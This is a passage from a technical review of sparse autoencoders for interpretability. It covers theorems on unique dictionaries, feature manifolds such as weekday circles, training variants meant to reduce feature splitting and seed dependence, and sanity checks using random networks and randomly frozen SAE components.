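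Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a broader uniqueness result. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, that the features' directions are sufficiently independent, and that every combination of K features occurs with widely varying strengths. Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active latents, and any smaller exact dictionary needs at least twice as many on some input.

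Real activations are unlikely to satisfy all these assumptions. In the GPT-2 experiments, the TopK SAEs with a k of 64 left 11% of the variance unexplained, so their reconstructions were not exact. Many combinations of features also never occur. For example, a text cannot mention a labrador without mentioning a dog. Peng and colleagues separately prove that, for some nested features, a large enough dictionary has latents that fire on nearly the right inputs for both the general and the specific feature, but their result doesn't determine the specific feature's direction.

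They also prove that a dictionary with too few latents can still recover the most common features if no feature always occurs with another. In two text embedding models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This fits the observation that frequent latents also recur more reliably across seeds.

Other theorems relax some assumptions but add others. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, but requires feature directions to be nearly perpendicular and identifies the smallest set of features that fits. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE has a unique best solution when it has exactly as many latents as there are features, no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and almost no input contains more than one feature. By contrast,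 SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active latents per token.

Even if a unique best dictionary exists, an SAE may not find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the best sparse description, even when the correct dictionary is known. It also notes that researchers do not yet know whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for a unique description. Disagreement between seeds could therefore mean that the network has no unique list of features, that the data do not determine the list, or that training fails to find it.

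## Features that are curves or surfaces rather than single directions

The uniqueness theorems assume that each feature has a single direction, but some properties need more than one. For example, a circle can represent that Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, but a single direction can't. Researchers call a curve or surface in activation space a manifold when a represented quantity varies continuously along it. An SAE has to approximate a manifold with separate directions, and many different sets of directions would work.

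### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one dimension. Points spread over a plane could represent a single two-dimensional feature, two independent features, such as latitude and longitude, or several features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates divides it into independent features or features that never occur together. A circle is irreducible. If one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent. Both are also nonzero at almost every point, so they don't represent features that never occur together.

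Engels and colleagues expected an SAE to represent a two-dimensional feature with many similar latents, because the sparsity penalty discourages using two latents at once to span the plane. So they grouped latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed GPT-2 Small's activations from one group at a time. In the reconstructions from three of the groups, weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively for irreducibility. They found few other examples they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

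They also tested whether networks use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly. They moved the model's activation at the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane recovered from a group of SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the weekdays. So a group of latents can identify something the network uses even if no single latent does.

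### Covering a circle with separate directions

Suppose that a quantity can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE covers it with m evenly spaced latents, activating one at a time. If a point lies at an angle φ from the nearest latent's direction, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where φ = π/m:

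worst squared error = sin²(π/m)

| Latents | Worst squared error with one active | Similarity of neighboring latents | Total activation at the same point with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 0.98 | 1.005 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the worst error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero, so there is no natural number of latents at which to stop. Dorrell's limit of one latent per ray sets no finite bound here, because a circle has infinitely many rays.

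If all positions on the circle are equally common, rotating the whole dictionary doesn't change the error, so the random seed could determine where the latents point. The arcs covered by a dictionary of 16 latents also needn't line up with those covered by a dictionary of eight. Unless the boundaries coincide, half of the 16 arcs cross a boundary between two of the eight broader arcs. The latents for those arcs have two parents, so even a single smooth feature can prevent the latents from forming a tree.

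A circle is therefore a simple source of both splitting and seed dependence, but the seed dependence would be too small for the usual test to detect. If two dictionaries each have eight latents evenly spaced around the circle, every latent is within 22.5 degrees (half a step) of one in the other dictionary. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.92, well above the matching threshold of 0.7. With four or more evenly spaced latents, every latent has a match above the threshold. One-to-one matching could still leave some latents unmatched if two runs put different numbers on the circle. Latents could lack a close counterpart only if the manifold occupied more dimensions, as in the earlier example of two sets of three perpendicular directions.

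An SAE can also activate two neighboring latents and reconstruct every point between them exactly. Adding latents then reduces only the total activation, shown in the last column. With an L1 weight of 0.1, going from eight latents to 16 lowers the loss at the worst point by only about 0.006. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes such a case in a language model that tracks the number of characters in the current line. Ten latents represent the count, usually with two active at a time, and interpolating between neighbors closely reconstructs a twisting curve of 150 points.

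### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a manifold:

- In compact capture, a small, fixed group of latents serves as a coordinate system for the whole manifold.
- In shattering, each latent fires on its own region, like the latents that cover the circle one at a time.
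- In dilution, many latents fire on overlapping regions, and no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture allows no more latents than the manifold has dimensions, counting a circle as two-dimensional because it lies in a plane. This standard is strict for an SAE because its activations can't be negative, so it normally needs four latents for a circle, two for each axis. Opposite latents on an axis never fire together, and the statistical test for capture penalizes the SAE for this.

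To find out when each case occurs, they created two million artificial inputs, each the sum of points from four manifolds. They drew the manifolds from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and helices. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number active at once from 3 to 25. With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the manifolds. The SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate number, and higher numbers led to dilution.

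The best number of active latents is less clear. Reconstruction from small groups was best with about four, but statistics on which latents fire together separated the manifolds most clearly with 8 to 16. With four active latents, each manifold in the input gets only one on average, while most of the manifolds occupy two to four dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined nine properties, including temperature, age, color and year. Reconstruction of each manifold kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's dimension, so they concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime. Among the latents for years, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others represented the decade. Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of the researchers work, published an accompanying post, *Can SAEs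 Capture Neural Geometry?* It describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature manifold and another for extreme heat at the other. The post places dilution between shattering and capture in how widely points share latents, but in the artificial data, dilution appeared at the highest numbers of active latents.

The Llama result may overstate how many latents a manifold needs. The sentences the researchers used for properties such as formality also differed in many other ways, and some of the additional latents may represent those differences. The artificial data did not have this problem, because the researchers knew exactly what each manifold contributed.

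Bhalla and colleagues suggest that latents may change between training runs because SAEs can cover the same manifold equally well in different ways. Decoder directions from different SAEs matched poorly, but the latents' activations along a given manifold had a very similar overall structure. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents occupy similar subspaces across seeds. However, any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve the manifold's shape, so some similarity is unavoidable. The comparison shows that different sets of latents can describe the same geometry, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation between seeds this explains.

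### Weekdays as seven separate states

The best-known circle, which represents the days of the week, may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that the phrases "very early" and "very late" moved Mistral 7B's activation for a weekday towards the previous or next day, suggesting that the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations moved in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far.

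They then had Llama complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next weekday changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the weekday circle that distinguished early from late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. So Llama represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

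Positions between weekdays didn't represent uncertainty either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the center of the circle as uncertainty grew. In ordinary web text, the activations for each weekday were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven weekdays together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

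Steering the activation around the circle at an early layer had a similar effect, changing the output little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. Steering at a late layer changed the output more smoothly, so a smooth response close to the output doesn't show that the representation is continuous. The model's scores for weekday words accounted for a substantial part, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

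If the weekday circle consists of seven points, seven latents can reconstruct it exactly, and an eighth would add nothing. The separate weekday latents that Bhalla and colleagues found could then be the right units rather than fragments of a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which are discrete, and note that properties such as color could be different.

### When a manifold takes up most of a dictionary

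For a manifold that really is continuous, the question is how many latents it would attract. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* calculates this under the assumption that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and each latent serves only one feature. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), and that its loss with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that frequency falls quickly down the list of features, while a small β means that extra latents help slowly but for a long time. The best number of latents for each feature is then proportional to

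pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because the common manifolds take an increasing share of the latents. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 1,000 times as large would include only about 126 times as many features. Even a single manifold can cause this slowdown. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α and all others were discrete, a dictionary of 100 million latents included only 3 million features.

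The researchers measured β by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points' distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2 instead of being fixed, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, enough for one in each direction along every axis.

The likely reason is the encoder's fixed threshold, which also made the "blue square" latent fire on a strongly blue circle. A ReLU latent that fires only within 22.5 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1 from the origin fires within about 62 degrees at a distance of 2 and never fires at 0.5. Engels and colleagues found that the strength of the weekday representation varies, so its full shape is closer to a cone than a circle, and real manifolds may often level off in the same way. This reasoning doesn't apply equally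 to TopK SAEs, which select latents by comparing them with one another. The scaling experiments included only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries have this problem. The researchers estimated α from how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in Gemma Scope SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless range. The measurement is weak evidence either way, because it covers only ranks 100 to 10,000 and the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features.

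If many latents covered a single curve, they would be packed closely together, so the researchers also looked for latents with similar directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest neighbor. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbor was above 0.97. In the one SAE the researchers examined, those neighbors did not fire on any of more than 250 million tokens, so the latents weren't sharing a manifold with them. An SAE for the image network Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may have been duplicates.

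This test could reveal a circle covered by about 26 or more latents, but it could easily miss a manifold that spans more dimensions. In eight dimensions, for example, 240 directions can all be at least 60 degrees apart, so no two would have a similarity above 0.5. The Gemma results are therefore evidence against latents covering simple curves very finely, but not against manifolds taking up many latents in general.

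### How much splitting manifolds explain

One-dimensional latents can't be the only cause of manifold splitting, because manifolds can also split when each unit has several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single latents with blocks of directions and proves that one block can hold a whole multidimensional feature. But *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that artificial manifolds still split, almost always between exactly two blocks. The blocks represented nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold, whereas latents on a circle cover different regions. Splitting continued even when there were only as many blocks as features.

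None of these studies measured what share of the splits in a language model's dictionary comes from manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues chose properties that they expected to vary continuously, so their results show that SAEs spread such properties over many latents, but not how often this happens across a dictionary. The best-documented splits, such as those of the base64 and punctuation latents, look discrete, and sparsity can produce them without an underlying manifold.

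The unstable latents in GPT-2 also give little support to the idea that manifolds are the main cause of seed dependence. Their descriptions are often about word fragments and seldom about anything that obviously varies by degree, though spelling could still have a geometry that these descriptions don't reveal.

If latents divide up a continuous manifold with evenly spread data, the boundaries between them should shift from one seed to another, and neighboring latents should often fire together. If they represent discrete categories, the boundaries should stay in the same places, since the difference between a comma and a period doesn't depend on the seed. Comparing boundaries across seeds could help with cases that are hard to classify by inspection, such as the many latents for "the" in different subjects. Physics and mathematics are separate fields, but a text can fall anywhere between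 them.

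## Training methods meant to prevent these effects

Several teams have changed SAE training to reduce splitting, absorption or seed dependence. Each change adds an assumption about features, for example that general features matter more than specific ones, or that features lie close to real activations. If the assumption is right, the new SAE should recover known features better, not just learn different latents. Testing these methods therefore also tests whether there is a definite list of features to find.

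### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones, like Russian nesting dolls. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ uses those in the next, and so on. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and a BatchTopK rule kept the latents sparse. The design is meant to place general features in the small dictionaries, on the assumption that these features reduce the error most when latents are scarce.

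Suppose that the smallest dictionary has a latent for a parent feature, and the latent for its child is only added in the next dictionary. If the parent's latent is inactive when both features are present, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, because it doesn't contain the child's latent. Its squared error is then 2 instead of 1. With λ = 0.1, this extra error is much larger than any reduction in the sparsity penalty from absorption.

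In a toy tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's latents for parent features stopped firing when child features were present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing and nearly matched the true directions. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still fired on that name.

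At an L0 of 40 on Gemma, the absorption score for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and the average number of latents needed for a letter fell from three to one. The latents' directions also overlapped less, which suggests less composition. However, explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these problems come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. Their evidence is good for absorption, because a dictionary with few gaps can describe the same activations almost as accurately. But the nested loss rewards broad latents wherever inputs share a direction, whether or not the network treats those inputs as a group. It also protects a parent latent from absorption only if the child latent is in a later group. The loss does nothing to discourage absorption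 within the last group, which has more than half of the latents.

The smallest dictionary can also hedge. In the earlier example, the single latent's child component was 0.24 times its parent component. If a second dictionary adds a latent for the child, and the two dictionaries' errors count equally, the total error ignoring the sparsity penalty is lowest when the first latent's ratio is about 0.12. Nesting would then remove the gap but leave about half of the child component in the first latent.

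### Extracting latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes every latent from the same activation vector, so it can count a shared component twice. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents in sequence:

1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
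3. Repeat with what is left, called the residual.

For the earlier activation x = (1.9, 2.2) and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the dot products are 1.9, 2.2 and 2.9. The algorithm picks the last direction, which leaves a residual of (0.16, −0.12). The dot products with the residual are 0.16, −0.12 and 0, so the algorithm then picks (1, 0), and the squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.014. Keeping the two largest of the original dot products would have added 2.2 × (0, 1) to a reconstruction that already contained too much of that direction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen and that the error keeps falling as the algorithm adds latents, a decrease that other SAEs do not guarantee.

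The added assumption is that features at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while features at the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 artificial features. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. When siblings overlapped only slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs turned the children's directions towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but made siblings point away from one another. Only the sequential SAE recovered both levels and the overlap among siblings, but it also failed when siblings overlapped strongly.

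Hedging could explain the Matryoshka result. If the parent's latent contains a little of each child, it adds a little of all three even when only one is present. That child's latent can correct this by pointing slightly away from the other two.

Most of the tests on real networks used vision models. The sequential SAE explained more variance at the same sparsity in four of them. In CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and for text, while more of the sequential SAE's latents responded to both. The sequential SAE needs an extra search through the dictionary for every active latent. Costa and colleagues do not present the design as a better SAE, and they expect it to fit poorly where features have no hierarchy.

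The stronger encoder doesn't prevent composition either. On a blue square, a latent for "blue square" has a dot product of 1.41 with the activation, while "blue" and "square" have 1 each, so the algorithm picks the combination first if the dictionary contains it. Bricken and colleagues argued for simple encoders on the grounds that the network's next layer could probably extract whatever a simple encoder can. That argument is weaker for the stronger encoder, because its sequence of steps may extract some features that the next layer can't.

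### Fixing the order of latents

Nesting puts latents into a few groups. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* aims to make separate runs agree by training the latents to have a definite order, which changes the directions the SAE learns. Peter and Søgaard point out that an SAE's reconstruction is the same whatever order its latents are in, so sorting a finished dictionary would only renumber them and would not make runs agree.

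Suppose activations vary in a plane, and more along one axis than the other. If we ignore sparsity, many pairs of directions reconstruct them equally well, but a single latent reconstructs them best when it lies along the axis with more variation. Requiring the first latent to reconstruct the activations well on its own therefore rules out most pairs. The paper says the ordered loss "effectively selects a canonical basis" from the many that the ordinary loss allows.

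In SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the first 128 or so latents were more consistent between runs with ordered training than with a Matryoshka SAE that used randomly chosen group sizes. Later latents were more consistent with the Matryoshka SAE. The paper's guarantees assume that the features have an order and that training uses that order.

Ordering the latents also does not work in every case. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, every direction is an equally good first choice. If two features nearly always occur together, the best single direction lies between them, so every run could learn the same first latent that mixes the two.

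### Anchoring latents to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limited where decoder directions can point. Ordinary decoder directions can point anywhere, including where no activation ever lies. In an archetypal SAE, the dictionary D is

D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are typical activations. The entries of W are not negative and each of its rows sums to 1, so every row of WC is a weighted average of typical activations. The term Λ allows small departures from these averages. Using all the activations would be too expensive, so the researchers grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centers.

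For dictionaries of 2,000 latents trained on the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched latents from different runs was 0.54 with TopK SAEs and 0.93 with archetypal SAEs. Explained variance was nearly the same (89.5% and 89.3%).

Some of this agreement may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix, so each latent starts at one of the cluster centers. If the runs used the same centers, their dictionaries started out the same, and their agreement would be weak evidence that independent searches find the same directions.

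Fel and colleagues also tested whether the latents were correct. They made 12 sets of collages, each collage showing four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and gave the SAE as many latents as there were objects in the set. For each object, they checked how well the best single latent indicated whether it was in the picture. Accuracy was about 95% for archetypal SAEs and 82% for TopK SAEs. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects in the set, so the improvement is larger than it appears from the two percentages.

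In another test, archetypal dictionaries usually contained directions closer to those an image classifier uses for its categories. With 32,000 latents on one vision model, the average similarity rose from 0.29 to as much as 0.50. But with 512 latents on a different model, the loosest setting of Λ did worse than a TopK SAE.

Anchoring improved both stability and the recovery of known objects, but it doesn't determine whether a latent represents "blue" or "blue square". The constraint permits either one, because a single blue square and the average of all blue things are both weighted averages of data.

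### Training on the network's output

In an earlier remedy, Braun and colleagues (2024) changed what the SAE has to reproduce by training it end to end. They replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and penalized differences between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. This method assumes that a feature is something that affects the output.

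They compared three SAEs that harmed the model's predictions about equally:

| Training target | L0 | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 |

An ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as either alternative. Its latents also had closer neighbors in the dictionary, which Braun and colleagues take as a sign of more splitting. Some of the fine distinctions in ordinary dictionaries therefore seem to help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's predictions.

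Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Output-only training also led to much larger errors in the activations of later layers, so the network was probably computing similar outputs in a different way. The latents of these SAEs also differed between seeds. Adding the later activations to the loss brought the network's computation closer to the original and made the latents more consistent.

### Pooling latents from many runs

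Gerasimov and colleagues combined the results of separate runs without changing the loss. They collected decoder directions from several SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each direction recurred. They then initialized a new dictionary of 16,384 latents with the most recurrent directions and trained it briefly.

The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench, with far fewer unstable latents. A dictionary built from the least recurrent directions did much worse. When the researchers trained a pooled dictionary further, some of its latents shifted towards directions that recurred less often. They take this as a sign that the less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just random errors.

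The method requires several full training runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that it doesn't show that one run could be equally stable without a tradeoff. It also assumes that recurrence across runs is a good reason to keep a latent. Pooling can remove latents that depend on a particular starting point, but it will keep "blue square" if the loss favors that latent in every run.

### The case for consistency

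Song and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of an SAE. Their practical reason is that interpreting latents takes a lot of work. If the latents change with every run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them and someone has to label each new dictionary from scratch. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private and outsiders can't check its latents against them. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it through particular latents also rely on those latents being well defined. And a set of canonical units would have to be unique, so finding one requires consistency.

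They also showed that similar directions tend to have similar meanings. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and had a language model rate how alike each pair's descriptions were, from 1 to 10. A sample of 20 pairs with a similarity above 0.58 (83% of all pairs were above this level) averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that as few as 30% of latents recurred between seeds, and suggested treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to break up activations rather than as a universal list. Song and colleagues reply that even a decomposition meant only to be useful is more useful when its parts are stable, and that an average similarity of 0.80 shows how much stability is possible. They also address the objection that strict standards could discourage exploration, answering that a single run is fine for exploring but that claims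 about causes or safety need a measured level of stability. Others would rather study circuits, the larger mechanisms that connect features, but Song and colleagues respond that a circuit is hard to validate if its parts change from run to run.

These are good reasons to report consistency and to distrust a latent that appears in only one run. But Song and colleagues go further and propose using agreement between runs as a stand-in for accuracy when the true features are unknown. In their artificial data, the two rose and fell together, and agreement between runs was never much higher than agreement with the true features.

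### When every run agrees on the wrong answer

Accuracy implies agreement if there are as many latents as features. If every latent in two dictionaries lies within 10 degrees of its true direction, matching latents are at most 20 degrees apart. Dictionaries can also agree without being accurate. If the decoder directions of several SAEs are fixed in advance to the same arbitrary list, they will be perfectly consistent but contain no information about the network.

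The archetypal SAE study provides a less extreme example. It also tested convex NMF, an older method that builds its dictionary from combinations of data points. Convex NMF was the most stable method on DINOv2, with an average similarity of 0.933 between runs, but it explained only 55% of the variance. In the collage test on the same model, it scored 76%, while TopK SAEs scored 81% despite a stability of only 0.54. The stability figures and collage scores come from different dictionaries, so they only allow a comparison of methods, but they still show that a more stable method can be less accurate.

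The artificial data of Song and colleagues could not easily have revealed this problem, because the data matched the design of the SAE. Every activation was a sum of a fixed number of randomly chosen directions, and the TopK SAE used the same number in the main comparison. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, examined what happens when the design and the data do not match. They worked out the region of activation space in which each kind of latent can fire. For a latent to respond to one concept alone, the concept has to fit that region, so each design presupposes a geometry:

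| SAE | Where a latent can fire | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In pyramid-shaped ranges of directions | Concepts differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates concepts |

The researchers designed SpaDE, a sparse autoencoder whose activations depend on the distance from the input to a set of learned points. The activations always sum to 1, but the number of active latents can vary.

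One test used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the others. For one of these clusters, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent had an F1 score above 0.5, although both types of SAE scored 1 on a cluster farther out. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE reconstructed a cluster well only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

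SpaDE has its own biases. It divided one of the clusters in the plane in two, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialized. They don't claim it is the best SAE, and they studied only concepts that exclude one another. They advise choosing a design that fits the geometry of the concepts, but for a language model that geometry is largely what researchers hope to learn from the SAE.

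Bhalla and colleagues describe a similar choice between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points. For a circle, the direction approach gives a few latents that span its plane, and the point approach gives latents that mark positions along the curve. Training runs could agree within each approach and still differ between approaches in the latents they find for the same circle.

Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds keeps the design's assumptions fixed, so it can't test them. Agreement between designs with different assumptions would be stronger evidence. If ReLU, TopK and distance-based SAEs all learn the same latent, it probably doesn't depend on the shape of the region where one design allows a latent to fire. It could still depend on what the designs share, such as sparsity and the training text.

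Training SAEs on a randomly initialized network can show whether a constraint produces agreement by itself. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, so the stability in the trained network was not just a product of the SAE design. The same control would be useful for archetypal SAEs, because if their latents were just as stable on a random network, the anchoring would be enough to explain the agreement.

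Neither comparison shows that the network uses a latent as a unit. Showing this requires an intervention whose outcome differs between rival lists of features, as with the letter S in "short". For example, changing the "blue" component of a blue square should disrupt the network's handling of the shape if "blue square" is one unit, but not if "blue" and "square" are separate units.

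## Do the features belong to the network or to the method?

An SAE can find latents in almost any collection of vectors, so finding them in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses them. Researchers can check this by training an SAE on a network that has learned nothing, or by making part of the SAE itself random. If a measurement gives much the same result in these cases, a good result is weak evidence that the latents are features of the network.

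### SAEs for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in some of these they also replaced the vectors that represent the input tokens. For 100 latents from each SAE, a Llama model described what activated the latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages had activated it.

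The scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained network in the largest model but were worse in the smallest. The researchers also ran the trained network with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell almost to chance. So a network may only need to represent each token consistently for its latents to get good descriptions.

This makes sense if many latents in a random network respond to a single token. "Fires on the word Tuesday" is an accurate description of such a latent, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones, where it was usually lower. This measurement distinguished trained networks from random ones when the description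 scores did not. However, a latent can respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract.

Dictionary size may explain why the random copies did better in larger models. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries could have a separate latent for every token.

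Random weights can also preserve more complicated structure in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few nonzero entries and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover it even if W is random. Random networks may also create apparent structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as it could when the inputs were sparse. They don't know which effect matters more in language models.

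Some earlier controls gave the opposite result. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, unlike the concepts behind particular words.

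Recurrence across seeds distinguishes trained from random networks more clearly. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, few latents were stable on the random GPT-2, and this held across a wide range of similarity thresholds. This is slightly surprising, since latents for single tokens might be expected to recur. One possible reason is that the dictionary had 16,384 latents for about 50,000 tokens, so each run could omit or combine different tokens. A random network might look more stable with a larger dictionary, so the control is worth repeating at other sizes.

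### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
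- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8.

The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. At an L0 of 160, a soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary version. For a BatchTopK SAE, automatic descriptions predicted where latents fired with an accuracy of 0.88 in the soft-frozen version and 0.90 in the ordinary one.

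The fully frozen SAEs did well on only some tests. Explained variance was about 0.6 with either the encoder or the decoder frozen, and only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen. But the researchers also tried predicting properties such as sentiment or language from a single latent. On this test, the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

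These results are less damaging to SAEs than they first seem, because a soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature's direction, the latent can move to

0.8r + 0.6f

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, r and f will usually be nearly perpendicular, so this direction has a similarity of 0.8 to r and about 0.6 to f. Every latent can therefore point substantially towards a feature, and its encoder can learn to fire on exactly the right inputs. In one of two versions, the researchers drew the starting directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they contained some information about the network.

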